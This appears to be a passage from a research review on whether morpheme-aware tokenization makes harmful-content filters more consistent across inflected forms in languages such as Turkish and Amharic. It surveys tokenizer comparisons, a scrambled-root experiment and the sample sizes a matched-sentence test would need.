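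Some analysers guess at words missing from their dictionaries. The files of TRmorph, a free Turkish analyser on GitHub, include a guesser for this. Neural networks can also learn to produce analyses without a dictionary. *Morphological analysis using a sequence decoder* (2018) describes one that gained less than 1% in accuracy when it chose among a rule-based analyser's suggestions instead of producing its own. With enough annotated text, a dictionary may therefore add little. But a guess can be wrong, since the "da" at the end of an unfamiliar word may or may not be a grammatical ending.

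How a spelling mistake affects the filter depends on where it occurs. Wrongly joining the clitic "da" to its noun doesn't hide the stem from the filter, but the mistake is hard to detect. It turns "araba da gördüm" ("I also saw a car") into "arabada gördüm" ("I saw it in the car"), which is also correct Turkish, so Arıkan and colleagues had to train a network on whole sentences to find such errors. The network handled 71 of 100 difficult sentences correctly, compared with 34 for Google Docs.

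A mistake inside the stem is more serious. If someone types "kitpalarda", the analyser can't match the word to "kitap" and may return nothing. People can also misspell words on purpose to evade a filter, and morphological analysis alone doesn't prevent this. An operator can run a spelling corrector first, but it might change an unfamiliar name into a listed word.

### Shared stems with different meanings

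Grouping the forms of a word can add false alarms even when every analysis is correct. The plural "customs" can mean border controls, while "custom" usually means a habit. If an operator lists "customs" and the program reduces it to "custom", the filter also flags "a local custom". Suppose each form occurs 100 times, and 90 uses of the plural are harmful but only 5 uses of the singular are. A filter that flags only the plural finds 90 harmful uses and raises 10 false alarms. One that flags both finds 95 harmful uses and raises 105 false alarms.

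Derived words pose a similar problem. The analyser that Öztürel and colleagues built divides "kitaplık" ("bookshelf") into "kitap" ("book") and -lık, so a filter that looks for the innermost stem would treat "kitaplık" as "kitap". *Morphological Disambiguation by Voting Constraints* lists this as a typical kind of ambiguity in Turkish, in which one analysis treats a word as its own dictionary entry and another derives it from a shorter word.

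The operator could stop the analysis at derivational endings, so that "kitaplarda" is reduced to "kitap" but "kitaplık" is not. The filter would then avoid flagging the word for bookshelf, but it would miss derived words that are as harmful as their stems. The boundary also varies between tools. Universal Dependencies' *UD for Turkish*, a guide to annotating Turkish grammar, counts -lık and -sız ("without") among the affixes that start a new grammatical word, while other schemes may leave them attached to the stem. Two filters with the same list could therefore treat "kitaplık" differently because their analysers follow different conventions.

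### Bytes instead of an analyser

Byte-level models avoid much of this work. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) notes that 256 symbols can represent any text without unknown tokens, and that this leaves a word's spelling and morphology visible to the model. "Kitap", "kitabı" and the misspelling "kitabi" share their first four bytes, and a classifier can learn from examples that they are related, without a lexicon or an analysis that could fail. It can also learn a new slang word along with its endings.

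A byte-level model has access to the letters, but nothing guarantees that it will give the same verdict for "kitap" and "kitabı", so its developers need enough training text in the language for it to learn the connection. In Amharic the connection is harder to learn, because the bytes for a character don't separate its consonant from its vowel. The word for "he broke" takes nine bytes, while the tokenizer that Antall and Saha built splits it into two tokens, a root and a vowel pattern.

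The main drawback of byte-level models is their long sequences. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports that a BPE token covers 4.57 bytes on average, so a message of 100 tokens becomes about 457 bytes. A standard transformer compares every position with every other, so it makes about 21 times as many comparisons. Many byte-level models therefore shorten the sequence early on, as Perspective's classifier does. Byte Latent Transformer groups bytes into patches of varying length, and MrT5 drops redundant positions.

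The evidence on whether byte-level models justify their extra computation depends on what researchers hold equal. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) describes these models as consistently behind subword models in training efficiency and in performance on later tasks. *Byte Language Models* (2026) found that byte-level models predicted text better than models with ordinary tokens when both had the same number of parameters, but worse when both used the same amount of computation in training. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) found that the extra computation largely disappears at scale for models that predict the next symbol, but remains substantial for models that learn by filling in masked symbols, possibly because masking breaks up the neighbouring bytes that would identify a word. None of these comparisons involved filters, which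 usually make a simpler decision about a shorter text.

### Cost and the languages that have analysers

A list of dictionary forms takes the least work where a good analyser already exists. It needs no examples of harmful text, and a moderator can check which word caused a verdict. It suits an operator who wants to block known words in Turkish, for example. A classifier that uses stems and endings is a better choice if the operator has labelled examples and needs to treat "with sugar" and "sugar-free" differently, but it also inherits the analyser's mistakes. A morpheme-based tokenizer is the hardest to add to an existing filter, because a model depends on the tokenizer it was trained with.

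A morpheme-based tokenizer may also produce longer sequences. In Amharic, the root-based tokenizer used 2.89 tokens per word, compared with 1.62 for BPE. Raja found the opposite in Tamil, with 1.86 tokens per word compared with 2.85, although the Tamil average counts each distinct word once, however common it is.

The analysis takes human work. Öztürel and colleagues had three people annotate each lexicon entry, with one of them settling disagreements. According to Raja, a new language needs a dictionary of roots, a catalogue of affixes, rules for sound changes and rules for dividing syllables. Raja estimates that Kannada or Telugu, which are related to Tamil, would take about a week of work. That estimate is untested and assumes that suitable grammars and dictionaries are available. The Tamil figures leave out words that occur only once or twice, which make up about 74% of the different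 words in the corpus and are probably harder to analyse.

Many languages have no analyser. Tables of word forms are more common, although Antall and Saha found neither for Hausa, a major language of West Africa. A program can extract roots from such a table by finding the longest sequence of consonants that the forms share. The Amharic words "he broke", "it was broken" and "breaker" have the consonants s-b-r, t-s-b-r and s-b-r, so the program extracts s-b-r. However, if a table contains only forms with the same prefix, the program treats the prefix as part of the root. Partly for this reason, 59% of the roots it extracted had four or more consonants, although most Amharic roots have three.

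## Whether morphology explains the gain

Evidence for premise 5 has to show that a morpheme-aware filter makes fewer mistakes when words gain endings or clitics, and that morphology is the reason. The second is harder to show, because a tokenizer that follows morphemes usually differs from BPE in other ways, such as how many tokens it produces per word.

### Stable tokens

SuTRA, the tokenizer that Rathore and colleagues built, kept the tokens for a word's root much more stable than BPE did when they altered words in Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati. Besides this effect on the root (root-affected distance, where lower is better), they measured the Jaccard overlap between a word's tokens before and after the alteration. It divides the number of tokens that the two versions share by the number of different tokens in both versions together:

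J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If a tokenizer keeps "cat" whole and cuts "cats" into cat + s, the two words share one token out of two, so the overlap is 1/2. If it cuts "cats" into c + ats, the overlap is 0. Even a split at the morpheme boundary scores below 1, because the ending adds a token.

The table gives the results for Marathi and includes two other tokenizers from the same study. SuperBPE is a variant of BPE, and MorphTok is an older tokenizer based on morphology. The last column scores Marathi-to-Hindi translations by how closely their letters match a reference translation.

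| Tokenizer | Token overlap | Root-affected distance | Boundary F1 | Translation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 36.6 |
| SuperBPE | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 16.3 |
| MorphTok | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 29.4 |
| SuTRA | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 38.8 |

SuTRA's overlap was also more than twice BPE's in Hindi (0.88 compared with 0.39) and Gujarati (0.79 compared with 0.32). But SuperBPE and MorphTok were also more stable than BPE, although they matched few morpheme boundaries and led to worse translations. In Gujarati, SuTRA matched morpheme boundaries slightly less well than BPE (0.58 compared with 0.59) but was still far more stable. Part of the stability may come from finer cuts, since all three tokenizers split words into more pieces than BPE did.

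The test is also weak evidence about grammar, because the alterations described in the study's supplement (swapping, deleting, replacing and inserting characters) produce typos more often than grammatical forms. Tokens spell out the text, so a typo inside the root must change the tokens that cover it, and SuTRA's very low scores suggest that most of the alterations fell elsewhere in the word. Stable tokens also don't guarantee correct classification, because a filter can be consistently wrong.

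### Tests on hateful and offensive text

The most direct comparison of tokenizers for detecting harmful language is in Turkish. In *Impact of Tokenization on Language Models*, Toraman, Yilmaz and colleagues (2022) trained five language models of the same design on 11.5 million Turkish documents, each with a different tokenizer. They then trained each model to label tweets as hateful, offensive or normal, using 90,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing. They repeated this ten times with different splits of the data.

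| Tokenizer | Unknown tokens in the tweets | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | almost none | 0.745 |
| BPE | none | 0.738 |
| Morphemes | 17% | 0.726 |
| Whole words | 52% | 0.648 |
| Single bytes | none | 0.607 |

The morpheme-based tokenizer came third, about 2 points behind WordPiece, a small but statistically significant difference. A larger Turkish model with an ordinary tokenizer reached 0.781, so the gap between the model sizes was greater than the gap among the three best tokenizers.

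The morpheme-based tokenizer was at a disadvantage because it used the output of a morphological analyser and did not divide stems any further. Every stem missing from its vocabulary of 16,600 entries became the same "unknown" token, and a filter can hardly recognise a rare insult that it receives as "unknown". The analyser also made mistakes, such as leaving "İstanbullular" ("people of Istanbul") whole. When Toraman and colleagues enlarged the vocabulary, the morpheme-based tokenizer caught up somewhat in two other tasks, but they did not repeat this with the tweets. Unknown tokens may not fully explain the gap, however. In a news classification test, only 2% of the tokens were unknown, and the morpheme-based tokenizer was still nearly 2 points behind BPE.

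This result is a reason not to expect morphology to easily improve overall performance, but it doesn't refute premise 5, because an F1 score on ordinary tweets doesn't measure how often making a noun plural changes a filter's classification.

For Arabic and Korean, the nearest evidence comes from Klemen and colleagues, who added grammatical labels to the input of comment filters and left the tokenizer unchanged. They tested six languages, including Turkish, with five runs per setting. The BERT-based filter gained about 1 point of F1 in Korean, which was within the variation between runs, and did no better in Arabic. The Korean test set had only 471 comments, giving a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so the test could easily have missed a small benefit. Hand-checked labels of the same kind did help models with a different task, working out the grammatical structure of sentences, but labels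 from a program brought BERT-based models no significant benefit there. Labelling errors may therefore explain some of the missing benefit in comment filtering, but BERT may also have learned most of the grammar that this task requires.

Later Turkish comparisons used other tasks. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* describes a tokenizer from 2023 that keeps suffixes whole and brought small but consistent gains over WordPiece in four tasks, including judging whether a text is positive or negative. As in harm detection, the model gives one verdict for a whole text. Less encouragingly, much of the verdict in both tasks may depend on a few strong words that any tokenizer handles well.

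### Dictionary forms with grammatical symbols

In *Mind Your Inflections! Improving NLP for Non-Standard Englishes with Base-Inflection Encoding*, Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) tested something closer to the change that premise 5 describes, because their altered English sentences differed from the originals only in inflection. They wanted language models to handle varieties such as Colloquial Singapore English, whose speakers often inflect words differently from speakers of standard English.

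Their method replaces each inflected noun, verb or adjective with its dictionary form and a symbol for the inflection. "Cats" becomes "cat" and a plural symbol, and "took" becomes "take" and a past-tense symbol. WordPiece then processes the result, so the model can still handle unfamiliar words.

Tan and colleagues trained BERT with and without this step and tested it on sentences whose inflections they had altered to mislead each model. The two tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another and answering questions about a text.

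| Task | Tokenizer | Original sentences | Altered inflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (accuracy) | WordPiece | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| Inference (accuracy) | Dictionary forms, then WordPiece | 83.0 | 76.1 |
| Questions (F1) | WordPiece | 72.8 | 59.3 |
| Questions (F1) | Dictionary forms, then WordPiece | 72.7 | 69.2 |

The dictionary forms prevented almost three quarters of the loss in both tasks and barely lowered performance on the original sentences. This is good evidence that a constant stem can make a neural model more consistent. But the model still lost 7 points in the inference task. The symbols had changed even where the dictionary forms had not, and nothing prevented those changes from affecting the model's output. Mistakes by the program that identifies parts of speech may also have contributed.

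Training on altered sentences was a strong alternative. After one extra round of such training, the model with plain WordPiece scored 83.9% on altered sentences from familiar kinds of text and 75.8% on those from unfamiliar kinds. The model with dictionary forms, after an extra round on unaltered sentences, scored about 81% on both. Morphology therefore helped most where the test text didn't resemble the training text. This is often the case for filters, because people write about new subjects all the time. But neither task was harm detection, and the experiment used the worst inflections that a search could find, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary grammar would mislead a model.

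Later attempts to put grammar into tokens have had mixed results. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* reports that in a 2024 study, adding grammatical tags to Turkish text generally harmed performance because the tags lengthened the text and the models could read only 512 tokens. Antall and Saha cite a translation system for Semitic languages that improved when its tokens separated roots from vowel patterns. They also cite a 2026 study of Arabic, in which language models could form new words from roots without a tokenizer that matched morphemes, and having such a tokenizer did not ensure that they could.

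### Real and scrambled roots in Amharic

Antall and Saha designed an experiment to measure how much of a tokenizer's gain comes from morphology. The task was to find the names of people, places and organisations, as well as dates, in Amharic news. They trained small models from scratch on 1,750 sentences and tested them on 500, with five runs per tokenizer. The average F1 was 16.74 with BPE and 25.85 with their root-based tokenizer, a gain of 9.11 points.

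The roots may not explain the whole gain, because the root-based tokenizer also splits words into more pieces than BPE does, and finer splitting can change F1 without any morphology. When Antall and Saha shrank BPE's vocabulary until it split Amharic words into about twice as many pieces, F1 rose by 7.7 points. In Hausa, however, finer splitting lowered F1 by as much as 10.7 points.

To separate the two effects, they built a version of the root-based tokenizer with scrambled roots. It divides every word in exactly the same way, but gives each word a root token chosen at random. The numbers in this table are invented:

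| Word | Real roots | Scrambled roots |
|---|---|---|
| säbbärä, "he broke" | root 17, vowels ä-ä-ä | root 402, vowels ä-ä-ä |
| säbari, "breaker" | root 17, vowels ä-a-i | root 88, vowels ä-a-i |

A word keeps its random token wherever it appears, so the model can still learn about words it sees in training. But it can no longer apply what it learned from "he broke" to "breaker", because "broke" and "breaker" don't share a root token. The vocabulary, the number of tokens in each word and the size of the model all stay the same.

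If S is the F1 score with a given tokenizer, the gain over BPE splits into two parts:

S(real) − S(BPE) = [S(scrambled) − S(BPE)] + [S(real) − S(scrambled)]

9.11 = 4.25 + 4.86.

The scrambled roots reproduced 4.25 points of the gain, or 47%, although they contain no information about which words are related. The real roots added the other 4.86 points. Finding this split required training the scrambled version, because the scores for BPE and real roots alone are compatible with any split.

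Antall and Saha then repeated the experiment with new code, a larger model and a different program for finding roots, which relied only on tables of word forms.

| Comparison | First implementation | Second implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled roots − BPE | +4.25 | −3.39 |
| Real roots − scrambled roots | +4.86 | +4.65 |
| Real roots − BPE | +9.11 | +1.25 |

In the second implementation, the effect of real roots was almost the same as in the first, and it was positive in all five runs. The effect of the other changes reversed, for reasons Antall and Saha could not identify. The total gain over BPE shrank to 1.25 points, too little to distinguish from chance. A researcher who had compared only BPE and real roots would have concluded from the first implementation that morphology helps a lot and from the second that it may not help at all. Most comparisons of morpheme-based tokenizers,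 including the Turkish one on hateful tweets, have no scrambled version, so readers could overestimate or underestimate the effect of morphology in the same way.

The scrambled version spreads words evenly across root tokens, but among real roots a common verb has many forms and a rare one has few. A model might benefit from that unevenness instead of the relationships between words. To test this, Antall and Saha also shuffled the real assignments, which kept the number of words for each root but broke up the families. Real roots still scored 2.9 points higher than the shuffled ones, and 5.2 points higher when the shuffling exchanged only words of similar frequency. These two results are less secure than the main one because they depend partly on a single run with real roots, which scored 29.4 while the other four scored between 21.3 and 23.7.

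### Reading a label from several tokens

The choice of which token states to use when labelling a word had a larger effect than the roots. The model has to give each word one label, even if the word consists of several tokens. A common method uses only the model's internal state at the first token, and another averages the states at all of them. The table gives F1 for the first implementation.

| Tokenizer | First token only | Average of all tokens |
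|---|---|---|
| BPE | 14.7 | 16.7 |
| Real roots | 12.5 | 25.9 |

With real roots, averaging over a word's tokens instead of using only the first raised F1 by 13.4 points. The first token may be a prefix, which gives little evidence of whether the word is a name. The root-based tokenizer scored below BPE when only the first token was used, though not significantly, and far above it with averaging. The choice of method could therefore decide which tokenizer seemed better. It mattered much less in two large pretrained models, where averaging changed F1 by less than 1 point.

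A filter usually gives one verdict for a whole text rather than a label for each word, so it has to combine information from all the tokens, for example by averaging their states or by using the state at one special token. A comparison of filters should use the same method for every tokenizer and, ideally, be repeated with at least one other method.

The Amharic experiment is the best evidence that morphology itself can help a neural model. Antall and Saha suggest that a shared root token lets a model combine what it learns from different forms of a word, each of which is rare in a small training set. A filter could benefit in the same way when a blocked noun appears in training mostly without endings. The benefit should shrink as the training text grows and includes more of the forms.

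The main reason not to apply the figure of almost 5 points to current filters is that it comes from small models. The two pretrained models in the study, which had ordinary tokenizers, reached F1 scores of about 69 and 75 on the same task, compared with 25.9 for the best small model. Because a pretrained model depends on its own tokenizer, Antall and Saha could not test whether real roots would improve those scores. In translation, they found no clear difference between real and scrambled roots, even in small models.

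### The same test on a filter

Their design would work for harm detection with few changes. Turkish would be a practical choice because it has a free analyser and a large set of labelled tweets. A researcher would train the same classifier three times, using BPE, real stems and scrambled stems. In the real version, "kitabı" and "kitapları" ("the book" and "the books" as objects) would share the stem token for "kitap". In the scrambled version, each would have a different random stem token. The training texts should leave out some forms of each stem, because a classifier can memorise the forms it was trained on, whichever tokenizer it uses.

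The test sentences would come in pairs that differ only in an attached morpheme. Suppose, as a harmless stand-in, that the filter should flag any sentence that recommends a book and pass any sentence that merely mentions one:

| Correct verdict | Without the plural ending | With the plural ending |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Bu kitabı oku, "read this book" | Bu kitapları oku, "read these books" |
| Pass | Bu kitabı kaybettim, "I lost this book" | Bu kitapları kaybettim, "I lost these books" |

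The first row gives the miss rate and the second the false-alarm rate, each with and without the ending. If shared stems make a filter more consistent, the plural should cause fewer extra misses with real stems than with scrambled ones. If both versions do equally well and both beat BPE, the improvement comes from something else, such as finer cuts. False alarms matter because a classifier that relies heavily on the stem might flag every sentence about books. The test should also include endings that ought to change the classification, such as -siz ("without"), to penalise a classifier that ignores endings.

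Sabadin and colleagues calculated how many sentences a comparison of this kind needs. If a filter's normal error rate is 10%, about 200 sentences per language give an 80% chance of detecting an error rate 10 points higher in one language. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. Each group of sentences being compared needs this many, so the four groups in the table above would require about 800 sentences per language for a 10-point difference and 3,200 for a 5-point one.

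A 10-point difference may be too much to expect, since the morpheme-based tokenizer and WordPiece differed by only 2 points on Turkish tweets. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of cases needed, so detecting 2 points would take about 5,000 per group. With fewer cases, chance alone produces gaps of that size. According to Sabadin and colleagues, two groups of 200 cases with the same true error rate of 10% differ by 2.4 points on average.

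Their calculation assumes different sentences for each language. Here all three classifiers would process the same sentences, which removes one source of random variation and should reduce the number of sentences needed. Using templates would increase that number, because sentences written from the same template are not independent, and 200 of them from 20 templates provide less information than 200 unrelated ones. Training the same classifier again can also change its results, as the unusual run in Amharic showed. Adding sentences doesn't solve that problem, so each version would need several training runs.

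None of the studies above ran this test on a safety filter. Toraman et al. and Klemen et al. tested filters, but without scrambled stems or matched sentences, and neither group tested them in Hebrew or Finnish. Antall and Saha used scrambled roots, but to find names. A less well-known study may have used scrambled roots to test a filter.

Training is not a serious obstacle. All the training for the Amharic experiments took about 10 hours on a single graphics processor, and Toraman and colleagues have published their Turkish models, including those with BPE and morpheme-based tokenizers. Having native speakers write and check the sentences would take more work. Even without new tokenizers, anyone could run those sentences through an existing guard model and count how often a plural or a clitic changes its classification. That would test premise 4 for the filters people use, although it could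 not show whether morphology would fix any errors it found.
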